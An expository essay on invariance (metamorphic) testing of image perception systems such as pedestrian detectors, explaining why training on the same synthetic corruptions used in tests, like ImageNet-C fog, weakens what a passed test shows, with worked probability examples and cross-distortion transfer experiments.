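# Data augmentation and the circularity of invariance tests for perception systems

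## How invariance tests and data augmentation use the same transformations

A perception system is software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, it might take a camera image and return a box around each pedestrian. Most such systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on example images. To test how well a network handles fog or a shaking camera, engineers often add fog or blur to existing photographs and check that the output does not change. They also make the same kinds of edits to training images to improve how the network handles these conditions. When engineers use the same set of edits for training and testing, a passed test is hard to interpret.

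### Testing without an oracle

Testing a program ordinarily requires a test oracle, which is some way to tell whether an output is correct. A calculator is enough to check a payroll program, but nobody can easily check that a program has found the shortest route through a large road network. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) addressed this problem in *Metamorphic Testing*, the technical report that gave the technique its name, by running such a program twice. Suppose the program returns a distance p from x to y. If every road in the network runs both ways, the distance from y to x must also be p. If the program returns a different distance, it has a bug, even though nobody knows the true distance.

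A *metamorphic relation* is a relation that should hold between a system's outputs on an input and on a transformed version of it, and a tester can check it without knowing the correct output. The original is the *source input* and the transformed version is the *follow-up input*. The outputs need not be equal. For example, to test a program that computes sines, *PSALM* (2025) pairs an angle x with −x, and the second output should be the first with its sign reversed. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) splits a relation into an input part, which specifies how to build the follow-up input, and an output part, which specifies what must hold between the outputs.

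Perception is harder to specify than route-finding because a pedestrian, unlike a shortest route, has no exact definition. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) considered what it would take to state formally that a car detects every pedestrian in every image, whatever the weather or camera angle. The statement would need an exact characterisation of what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Anyone who could read the number and position of pedestrians off an arbitrary image without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve. Defining a pedestrian by its parts doesn't help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries a definition in terms of legs, torso, arms and head, but each part is as hard to specify in pixels as the whole pedestrian.

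Most test sets come with labels that people made by hand, but labelling is slow, and someone first has to photograph the scenes in conditions such as fog. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, gives these reasons for synthesising bad weather instead of collecting images of it.

### The invariance relation

Most metamorphic relations for perception require the output to stay the same, or nearly the same. This is an *invariance relation*, and it has a compact form:

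d(f(x), f(t(x))) ≤ ε

Here x is the source input, an ordinary image, and t is the transformation, so t(x) is the follow-up input. The system under test is f, and its two outputs are f(x) and f(t(x)). The function d measures how far apart two outputs are, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. For a classifier, which returns a single label, d can be 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones, with ε set to 0. Systems that return positions need an ε above 0. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets separate tolerances for the extracted path and for the detected objects. One of its relations changes the weather to snow and keeps the lane's direction and angle fixed.

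A pedestrian detector returns three boxes for a photograph of a street with three people in it. A program adds synthetic fog to the photograph, and the detector runs again. To compare the results, the tester pairs boxes from the two runs and, for each pair, divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. The distance between two paired boxes is 1 minus this ratio. Let d be the largest distance over all pairs, or 1 if any box has no partner, and let ε be 0.3.

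The tester can check the relation without labeling where the people are. If a box 40 pixels wide shifts 4 pixels sideways in the foggy image, the original and shifted boxes share 36 pixels of width and together span 44. The ratio is about 0.82, so the distance d is about 0.18 and the relation holds. If the detector returns only two boxes for the foggy image, d is 1 and the tester records a violation.

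The verdict can be wrong in two ways. If the detector misses a fourth person in both versions, there is no violation, because the relation compares the outputs with each other and not with the actual street. The fog may also be so thick that humans can't see the far pedestrian either, in which case the lost box is not the detector's fault. But a transformation too weak to change anything gives a trivial test. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, require t to be strong enough to expose weaknesses while leaving the image's category intact.

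A test suite repeats the check over many images and many settings of t. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, describe a simple score for classifiers. An image counts as 1 if the prediction is unchanged under every transformation in the set and as 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over images. They acknowledge that this is a stand-in for true invariance. True invariance to fog would cover every pair of images that differ only in fog. No one can collect all of those pairs, so testers simulate the variation with a chosen set of functions, and the suite therefore measures invariance to those functions.

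### The same function in the training pipeline

*Data augmentation* means training on transformed copies of the training images, usually with their labels unchanged. In ordinary training, the procedure runs the detector on an image x, measures the error between f(x) and the boxes y that a person drew, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. With augmentation, the procedure also applies t to x, often at a random strength, and measures the error between f(t(x)) and the same y. Keeping y is legitimate because adding fog to an image doesn't change where the pedestrians are. The invariance relation rests on the same assumption, so a function that suits augmentation nearly always suits invariance testing, and vice versa.

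The fog function can be used in both the street detector's training pipeline and its test suite. In training, it adds fog to the photographs, and the detector learns to draw the same boxes as it would without the fog. In testing, it adds fog to photographs the detector has not seen, and the tester checks that the boxes do not change.

A line of algebra shows how directly the training serves the test. If d obeys the triangle inequality, as distances normally do, then

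d(f(x), f(t(x))) ≤ d(f(x), y) + d(y, f(t(x)))

Ordinary training shrinks the first term on the right, and augmentation shrinks the second. Once both are small, the left-hand side, which is the quantity under test, must be small too. Strictly, this holds only for the training images, but much of the effect will carry over to new photographs if the network generalises normally.

Some training methods use an invariance relation itself as the training objective, without a label. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024) builds on one such method, FixMatch, among other algorithms. FixMatch takes the network's confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the training target for a heavily altered copy.

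Researchers commonly use the same function to test a model and to augment its training data, and they say so openly. Software-testing tools since DeepTest, an early example, have used simulated weather to look for faults in driving networks. TigAug, by Lu and colleagues, also uses its transformations to repair the networks. Lu and colleagues require a traffic-light detector to give the same output on a clear image and on its foggy, snowy or blurred version. Their fog comes from imgaug, a Python library for image augmentation, at severity 2. They apply it to the test images to find errors. They then apply it to the training images, add a random fifth of the results to the original training set, retrain the detector, and run the foggy test again.

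### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of such transformations, to measure how well image classifiers withstand *corruptions*. These are low-level degradations of an image, such as noise, blur or simulated weather, that leave its content recognisable. ImageNet-C applies 15 of them to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

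| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the validation set. The functions include some randomness where possible. For example, the diamond-square algorithm generates a new fog pattern for every image. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) lists occlusions, translations and rotations among the missing corruptions.

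Scoring starts from the error rate, the share of images that a classifier f labels wrongly. Write E(f, s, c) for its error rate under corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a fixed reference, the 2012 network AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

This is the corruption error, usually given as a percentage. Its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which is 100 for AlexNet by definition. Lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later, widely used network, scored 66 on fog, 89 on frosted-glass blur and 76.7 on average.

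Part of that improvement only reflects ResNet-50's lower error rate on clean images, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures how much accuracy the network loses under corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet.

ImageNet-C compares predictions with human labels rather than with the prediction on the clean image, so it is not quite a metamorphic test. The related benchmark ImageNet-P is closer, because it counts how often a classifier's prediction changes along a sequence of slightly altered frames. The difference hardly matters for the question of training on the test, because the transformation t is a known function in both.

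Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated this problem and wrote that networks should not be trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Their protocol is slightly less strict: the practice is "discouraged", and researchers "should clearly state" whether they trained on the corruptions. In an appendix, they add that directly fitting the corruption types "should be avoided" because it would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. Nothing enforces these rules. They also permit standard cropping and mirroring, as well as training with other distortions such as uniform noise, which closely resembles the Gaussian noise in the test. For tuning, the benchmark supplies four extra corruptions, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some later work reverses these roles. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the teacher networks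 on the 15 test corruptions and evaluates the students on the four extras.

The software makes the rule easy to break. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size, applied them to street scenes, among other images, and released the functions as an installable package. They warned that the corruptions were not meant for augmenting training data. The augmentation library imgaug now wraps that package and, according to its documentation, produces identical outputs, so a developer can add the benchmark's own fog to a training pipeline in one line.

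Developers also have an incentive to train on the transformations used in the test. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant direction in research on corruption robustness. Much of that research follows the convention of keeping the exact test functions out of training, but a company that tests its own detector is not bound by it.

### Reused transformations and reused images

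The circularity problem arises when a developer trains a network on images altered by t and an assessor then tests whether the network is invariant under t. A pass may show only that the training worked. The assessor wanted to learn about real fog, or about disturbances that no one had thought of, and may learn little about either.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, likewise note that anyone who knows a benchmark's test corruptions can apply them during training and "trivially adapt to the test distribution". In *MNIST-C*, a corruption benchmark for handwritten digits, Mu and Gilmer (2019) trained a small network on clean digits and measured 91.68% accuracy on foggy ones. After further training on foggy digits, the same network design reached 99.29%, close to its original accuracy on clean digits.

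Using the same transformations in training and testing is easy to confuse with ordinary leakage, in which the test items themselves appear in the training data and inflate scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an example of leakage in language models. One copy of a model, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks, averaged 53.27%.

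When training and testing use the same transformation, they can overlap even if no test image enters the training set. Lu and colleagues removed duplicates, split their photographs into training, validation and test sets, and made the foggy training images only from training photographs and the foggy test images only from test photographs. This meets the usual standard for separating training and test data, but the same fog function produced both sets of foggy images.

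*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends countering leakage with withheld variants of a benchmark, or with test sets built after the training data was collected. Neither helps if the tester still applies the transformation t used in training. A street photograph taken after training is new to the detector, but the fog added to it comes from a generator the detector has trained on. A search for duplicate images won't reveal this reuse. To find it, the assessor has to know what the training pipeline did to its images.

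The failures also differ. A network that has memorised leaked images may fail on new ones, whereas a detector trained with synthetic fog may well handle synthetic fog on streets it has never seen. That is a real ability, but it is an open question how far it extends beyond the function used to generate the training fog.

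## What a passed test shows when the model was trained on it

Suppose the street detector was trained on synthetic fog, and its boxes do not move when a tester adds the same fog to new photographs. This is good evidence that the detector is invariant to the fog function, even though it was trained on that function. Because of that training, however, the result is much weaker evidence that the detector will work in real fog.

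### Invariance to the transformation itself

Ordinary training and augmentation together shrink the distance that the test measures, as the triangle inequality showed. If t leaves the true labels unchanged, the same inequality caps the share of images on which a classifier violates the relation:

violation rate ≤ error rate on x + error rate on t(x)

A classifier that mislabels 2% of clear photographs and 3% of foggy ones can violate the relation on at most 5% of photographs. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write out what augmented training minimises, with θ for the network's weights, g for a random transformation and L for the loss, a measure of error:

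(1/n) × [E L(θ, gX₁) + … + E L(θ, gXₙ)]

where X₁ to Xₙ are the labelled training images and E is the average over the random choice of g. If g is the fog function at a random strength, this is the error on foggy images, measured on the training set. So the training objective contains one of the two terms that cap the test score.

A detector could do well on its training images by memorising them, so the tester uses new ones. If the tester draws N new photographs at random and finds no violation, the violation rate is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. For 3,000 photographs, that is 0.1%. The bound doesn't depend on how the detector became invariant, so it is the same whether or not the detector was trained on the fog function. It holds only if the new photographs come from the population that the detector will encounter in use.

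### What the theory of augmentation proves

Most mathematical results on why augmentation helps rely on assumptions that fog does not meet. Chen and colleagues assume that the transformations form a group, as rotations do, meaning that applying two in succession gives another transformation in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. They also assume exact invariance, meaning that a transformed image is as likely to occur in the data as the original. Under these assumptions, averaging a function over all transformed copies of an image leaves its mean unchanged and never raises its variance. Averaging the training loss this way gives a less noisy estimate from the same number of images. In one simulation, they estimated the mean of a 100-dimensional normal distribution that stayed the same when the order of its coordinates was reversed. Averaging over the reversal halved the mean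 squared error.

Fog violates both assumptions. It destroys detail, so no function can undo it exactly, and a set of clear-day photographs looks different after a program has fogged them all. Chen and colleagues set noise augmentation aside for a similar reason, because adding noise "cannot possibly lead to exactly invariant distributions". For transformations that preserve the data only approximately, they prove a weaker result, in which averaging still reduces variance but the error bound gains a bias term that grows with the distance between the original and the transformed data. Augmentation may then help or hurt, depending on which effect is larger. *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk* (2025) covers a wider range of augmentations than the group theory does, and takes it as obvious that all of them shift the data population.

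*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data, using the largest change that an augmentation can make to an input. Small changes keep the training data realistic but do little against overfitting. Large changes make the network depend less on individual training images but add bias. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, 2022) finds that plain augmentation is suboptimal in all three of the theoretical settings it studies. In two of them, an optimal learner has to treat original and transformed images differently.

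These theorems concern accuracy on the original kind of data, not on real fog, and they don't guarantee that an augmented network is invariant to t. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) prove that a linear model with a strictly convex loss does become exactly invariant, but deep networks are neither linear nor convex to train. They also trained deep networks on MNIST handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As training went on, the networks' outputs became steadier under rotation for new digits but less steady for pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, a collection in the same format. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also reports this experiment, and notes that networks trained on clothing behaved differently from those trained on digits. Its tentative explanation is that clothing is more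 varied, and that learned invariances interpolate between training images but extrapolate poorly beyond them.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports a similar result for small shifts of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Augmentation made networks more stable mainly for images that a program had shifted the same way as in training, for example against the same black background, and there was no sign of a general invariance to shifts.

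Invariance learned on some classes of object may also fail to transfer to others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on MNIST digits rotated to eight angles, but left out the upright pose of one digit. Three common kinds of network did well on new images in the trained poses and much worse on the missing upright digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more closely spaced angles did. In their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, they succeed when classes are far apart and poses are close together. Under this theory, standard networks have no mechanism for learning rotation itself and applying it to a new class.

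*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a strong positive result about the average output of all the networks that random starting weights could produce. This average respects the symmetry exactly, on any input, if the transformations form a suitable group and neither the architecture nor the starting weights favour any direction. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for individual networks, and a car usually runs one network or a few.

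A test that compares only final labels can miss all this. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that networks trained on augmented data kept high accuracy on transformed images, but their raw class scores still changed a lot, unlike those of a network with built-in invariance. The street detector's bound of 3/N is therefore sound for photographs like the ones in the test, but a tester who moves to a new city or a new class of road user should measure again.

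### When the transformation is the requirement

How much a pass is worth depends on what t is doing in the test. Write r(x) for the picture that the camera would have taken of the same scene under the real condition. The buyer of the detector cares about the distance between f(x) and f(r(x)), and the triangle inequality gives

d(f(x), f(r(x))) ≤ d(f(x), f(t(x))) + d(f(t(x)), f(r(x)))

The test measures only the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between the detector's output on the simulated condition and its output on the real one.

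Sometimes t and r are the same. Suppose the deployed camera compresses every frame with a particular JPEG encoder at a fixed quality setting, and the engineers use that encoder and setting in both training and testing. The second term is then zero. Training on the transformation is legitimate, because engineers who know exactly what the camera will do to the image should prepare the network for it. A pass on fresh photographs is direct evidence that the detector meets the requirement. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) proves guarantees for the case where transformations from some class relate the training data to the test data. It describes learning as a game against an adversary who picks the worst transformation in the class. The guarantees cover only that class, and a firmware update that changes the encoder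 could take the camera outside it.

Synthetic fog is a *proxy* for real fog, which nobody can reproduce exactly. Real fog thickens with distance and spreads the glow of headlights, and it often comes with a wet road. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random pattern blended over the picture, with no information about distance. Training on this pattern reduces the first term in the inequality, which the test measures, but there is no particular reason for it to reduce the unmeasured second term.

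One test suite can contain both cases. Lu and colleagues use a single relation for weather and for camera effects. An engineer could in principle measure a camera effect on the actual camera and reproduce it closely, but could not do the same for snowfall. The relation's formula is the same for both, so a reader of the test report needs to know where each transformation came from.

### A worked example

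A test on synthetic fog can still be informative about real fog. If a detector passes without ever having seen synthetic fog, its stability must have another source, perhaps a reliance on shapes that survive a loss of contrast, and that may well work in real fog too. If the detector trained on the fog function used in the test, a much simpler explanation for the pass is that it learned to handle that function's output.

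Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. All the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose 30% of candidate detectors are robust to real fog. A robust detector passes the synthetic test with probability 0.95, whether or not it trained on the fog function. A detector that isn't robust passes with probability 0.2 if it never trained on the function, and with probability 0.9 if it did. For a detector that passes without having trained on the function,

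P(robust | pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

and for one that trained on it,

P(robust | pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

| | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on t | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Trained on t | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The likelihood ratio, the probability that a robust detector passes divided by the probability that a non-robust one does, measures how strongly a pass supports robustness. It is 4.75 without the training and about 1.06 with it. At a ratio of 1, a pass would be no evidence either way. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.9. If training raised a non-robust detector's chance of passing only to 0.6, the posterior would be 0.40, still well below 0.67.

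Training on synthetic fog may itself make a detector more robust to real fog, so the trained detector may deserve a higher prior than the 0.3 assigned to both. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how some augmentations can improve robustness to shifts in general, including corruptions and changes of domain. It finds that the augmentations that rarely help produce few images very close to the original. A higher prior would leave the likelihood ratio unchanged, however. The trained detector would need a prior of about 0.66 to reach 0.67 after a pass, so nearly all of that confidence would have to come from separate evidence that this kind of training works in real fog.

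### Counting families instead of images

Adding ten thousand photographs to a weak test would give a very precise estimate of the violation rate under the fog function, but it wouldn't show whether the detector can handle other kinds of fog. The same function fogged every photograph, and the detector's training on that function explains a pass on all of them.

To learn about conditions beyond the one in the test, the tester has to vary the transformation. Two transformations with nearly the same effect provide little more evidence than one, so the natural unit to count is the *transformation family*, a group of transformations with visual effects similar enough that training on one tends to help with the others. In the invented example, assume that the results for different families are independent once we know whether the detector is robust. Three passes on families that the detector never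 trained on, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 each, then raise its probability of being robust from 0.30 to 0.98. Three passes on families that it did train on, with a ratio of 1.06 each, raise it only to 0.34.

The number of families also limits what a perfect score can mean. Suppose a tester draws n families at random from some large population, and a share q of that population would make the detector fail. The chance that all n pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

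q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families drawn, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |

ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million corrupted images. If each of its 15 corruptions counted as a separate family, a perfect record on them would still leave room for failure on up to 18% of families. But its three kinds of noise look much alike, and so do several of its blurs. If its four categories are counted as the families instead, the bound rises to 53%.

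Even these figures are generous, because the formula assumes a random draw from a known population, and nobody has a list of all the ways an image can go wrong. Liao and colleagues face the same problem when they define true invariance over images that are "largely similar" apart from one kind of variation. They concede that "largely similar" is imprecise and subjective. Mintun and colleagues accept that a benchmark can only approximate robustness and ask that its corruptions be representative, but that also requires a known population.

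In practice, testers choose transformations that are easy to program, and many of these are already in the augmentation libraries that developers use. Such a sample probably favours families that the detector handles well, which would make the true share of failures larger than the bound suggests. Once a developer has seen which families failed and has retrained on them, those families are also no longer a random sample for testing that detector. The formula also gives every family the same weight, although a driver in northern Europe meets fog far more often than frosted glass.

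A tester could get closer to the assumption by listing conditions for a particular road network and choosing from the list at random after training. The bound would then be valid for the listed conditions, and its relevance to the road would depend on how complete the list was. I would treat the table as showing the most that n passes could establish if the sampling were perfect.

### Invariance that goes too far

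A useless system can get a perfect invariance score. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image passes every invariance relation because its output never changes, so d is always 0, for any transformation and any number of families. A detector that never returns a box does equally well, because its output never changes either.

The first remedy is to measure accuracy on ordinary labelled images as well. If t leaves the true labels unchanged, the two measurements combine neatly:

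accuracy on t(x) ≥ accuracy on x − violation rate

A classifier that is right on 95% of clear photographs and changes its answer on 2% of them under fog must be right on at least 93% of the foggy ones. Requiring high accuracy on the clear photographs also rules out a classifier that gives every image the same answer, because its accuracy on them is very low. But a network can be accurate on ordinary images and still ignore changes that should alter its answer.

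Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Only some of those numbers determine the class scores. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first image. The classifier was competitive, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. A similar attack, which searched for such images step by step, worked on an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the usual training loss, which a network can minimize by using just enough evidence to predict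 the label.

Training for invariance can make a classifier more likely to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST classifier with a guarantee that no finite test could establish. For 87% of test digits, it is mathematically proven to give the original image's correct label however the image is altered, provided that no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people labelled the edited images along with unaltered ones. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the 50 because it kept its original answers,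 as the proof guaranteed.

The proof was correct, but it established the wrong relation, because a change of 0.4 per pixel can turn some digits into others. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to withstand larger and larger changes, agreement with the human labellers fell as the training limit rose. Classifiers trained with a limit of 0.2 already did worse than undefended ones on edits of 0.3 and above. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained for this kind of robustness are more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended ones.

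Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining a measure of similarity good enough to solve the problem is as hard as the original task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could label any new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. So choosing t and its strength brings back the difficulty of defining a pedestrian, which invariance relations were supposed to avoid.

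Augmentation helps somewhat when the engineers are sure that the transformation is irrelevant to the label. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to robust training, and the resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended classifier did. Nobody can be sure that thick fog is irrelevant to the label. If the training pipeline adds fog until a distant pedestrian has vanished but keeps the label, the detector may learn to draw a box where pedestrians usually stand. It would then pass the invariance test in thick fog, and might keep drawing the box after the pedestrian had left.

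## Experiments that train on one distortion and test on another

The worked example with Bayes' theorem assumed that a detector can learn the test's fog function without becoming robust to real fog. Researchers can't test that assumption with synthetic images alone, but since at least 2016 they have used such images to study the simpler question of whether training a network on one distortion improves its performance on another. Training on a distortion nearly always helps with that distortion, but the benefit for other distortions varies widely between experiments.

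### Blur

An early experiment gave fairly encouraging results. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, an image classifier trained on mostly sharp photographs, and fine-tuned it (briefly continued its training) on ImageNet photographs blurred in various ways. They used a disk-shaped filter to imitate an out-of-focus lens, a straight line for a moving subject, and random curved paths for a shaking camera. The scores below are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

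| Images used for fine-tuning | Sharp | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and strong defocus | 91.0% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Training on either defocus or camera shake improved performance on the other. Training on camera shake also improved performance on horizontal motion, but training on defocus made it slightly worse. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while horizontal motion removes it in only one. So whether two blurs belong to the same transformation family can depend on the training set. A held-out test on horizontal motion would be much more informative for a network trained on defocus than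 for one trained on camera shake.

The camera-shake score of 88.8% comes from training on the test, because the same program generated the training and test paths with the same settings. The 82.4% score on defocus is better evidence of transfer.

Training on a distortion doesn't guarantee a good score on it either. The same researchers tested a network that labels every pixel with an object class on blurred images. Strong defocus cut its score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, from 70.0% to 23.1%. Fine-tuning on blurred images raised the score only to 43.0%, because blur removes detail at the boundaries between objects and training can't restore it.

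### Two kinds of noise

The best-known failure of transfer is in Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. They then trained 20 versions of ResNet-50 from scratch:

- Nine networks each trained on one kind of image for 100 passes through the data. The kinds were ordinary colour, greyscale, reduced contrast, low-pass filtering (a blur), high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which scrambles the positions of an image's wave components), rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise.
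- Nine more trained for 200 passes on uniform noise and one of these kinds in equal parts. For one of the nine, both parts were uniform noise.
- The last two trained for 200 passes on everything except one kind of noise.

Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people. For comparison, human observers in a darkened laboratory saw each test image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories.

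Every network trained on a single distortion beat the human observers on that distortion. With contrast reduced to 5%, for example, the network trained on reduced contrast was right 89.4% of the time and the observers 47.6%. The results for the two kinds of noise, at an intermediate strength, were as follows.

| Training images | Accuracy on uniform noise | Accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
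| Ordinary colour photographs | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise only | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise only | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Both kinds of noise | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Everything except uniform noise | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| Human observers | 45.6% | not measured |

An assessor who tested the second network only on uniform noise would have concluded that it was far more robust to noise than people are, but the same network performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. More varied training data hardly helped. The network in the fifth row had trained on eight kinds of image, including salt-and-pepper noise, and still reached only 11.0% on uniform noise.

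Geirhos and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding either kind of noise, so a difference in preparation can't explain this result. The preparation may, however, explain why the network trained only on uniform noise scored 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs, which were not in its training data. Accuracy on sharp images collapsed similarly after training on defocus alone. Such failures are one reason developers mix clean images into augmented training.

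Training on uniform noise helped somewhat with low contrast. Training on colour photographs alone gave 13.1% accuracy at 5% contrast, and adding uniform noise to the training raised this to 46.3%. The noisy images already had reduced contrast, so the network had probably had some practice with low contrast. It had also trained for twice as long. Geirhos and colleagues warn that longer training may account for much of the improvement in this group of networks, since doubling the training on uniform noise alone raised accuracy on uniform noise from 80.3% to 89.8%.

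### A familiar transformation on unfamiliar images

Geirhos and colleagues changed the distortion between training and testing but kept the same kind of photograph. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss used a simple, familiar transformation and examined which photographs the networks handled poorly. They shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, a change people can't see. The networks had trained on random crops of each photograph, so their training already included many small shifts.

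One version of ResNet-50 still changed its top answer on 14% of the photographs when Azulay and Weiss cropped them as in training, and on 29% when they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background. The more modern networks changed their answers about 10% of the time when the shrunken photographs were nearly the full input size, and about 30% of the time when they were less than half that size.

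Azulay and Weiss traced the problem to the habits of photographers. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. A network can therefore fit its training data by becoming invariant to shifts of centred close-ups, without becoming invariant to shifts of a small dog in a corner. To test this, they scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using a network's internal features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the crop used in training. Networks with an added blurring step, which should make them less sensitive to shifts, still changed their answers on up to 20% of atypical photographs.

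An average violation rate can hide frequent failures on unusual inputs. If most of the street detector's test photographs show pedestrians at a middle distance on a pavement, the average can be low even if the detector often fails on a child lying in the road. A tester can check for this by grouping the source inputs by how typical they are and reporting the rate for each group.

### When noise training does transfer

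Two years after the failure with uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported much better results with Gaussian noise, which randomly changes each pixel. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs, adding noise to half the images in every batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so they also reported average accuracy without the three noise corruptions, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

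The gains were uneven. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the noise training.

| Category | Before → after |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 29 → 58, shot 27 → 59, impulse 24 → 57 |
| Blur | defocus 39 → 47, frosted glass 27 → 38, motion 39 → 43, zoom 36 → 42 |
| Weather | snow 33 → 35, frost 38 → 44, fog 46 → 44, brightness 68 → 68 |
| Digital | contrast 39 → 39, elastic 45 → 50, pixelation 45 → 55, JPEG 53 → 62 |

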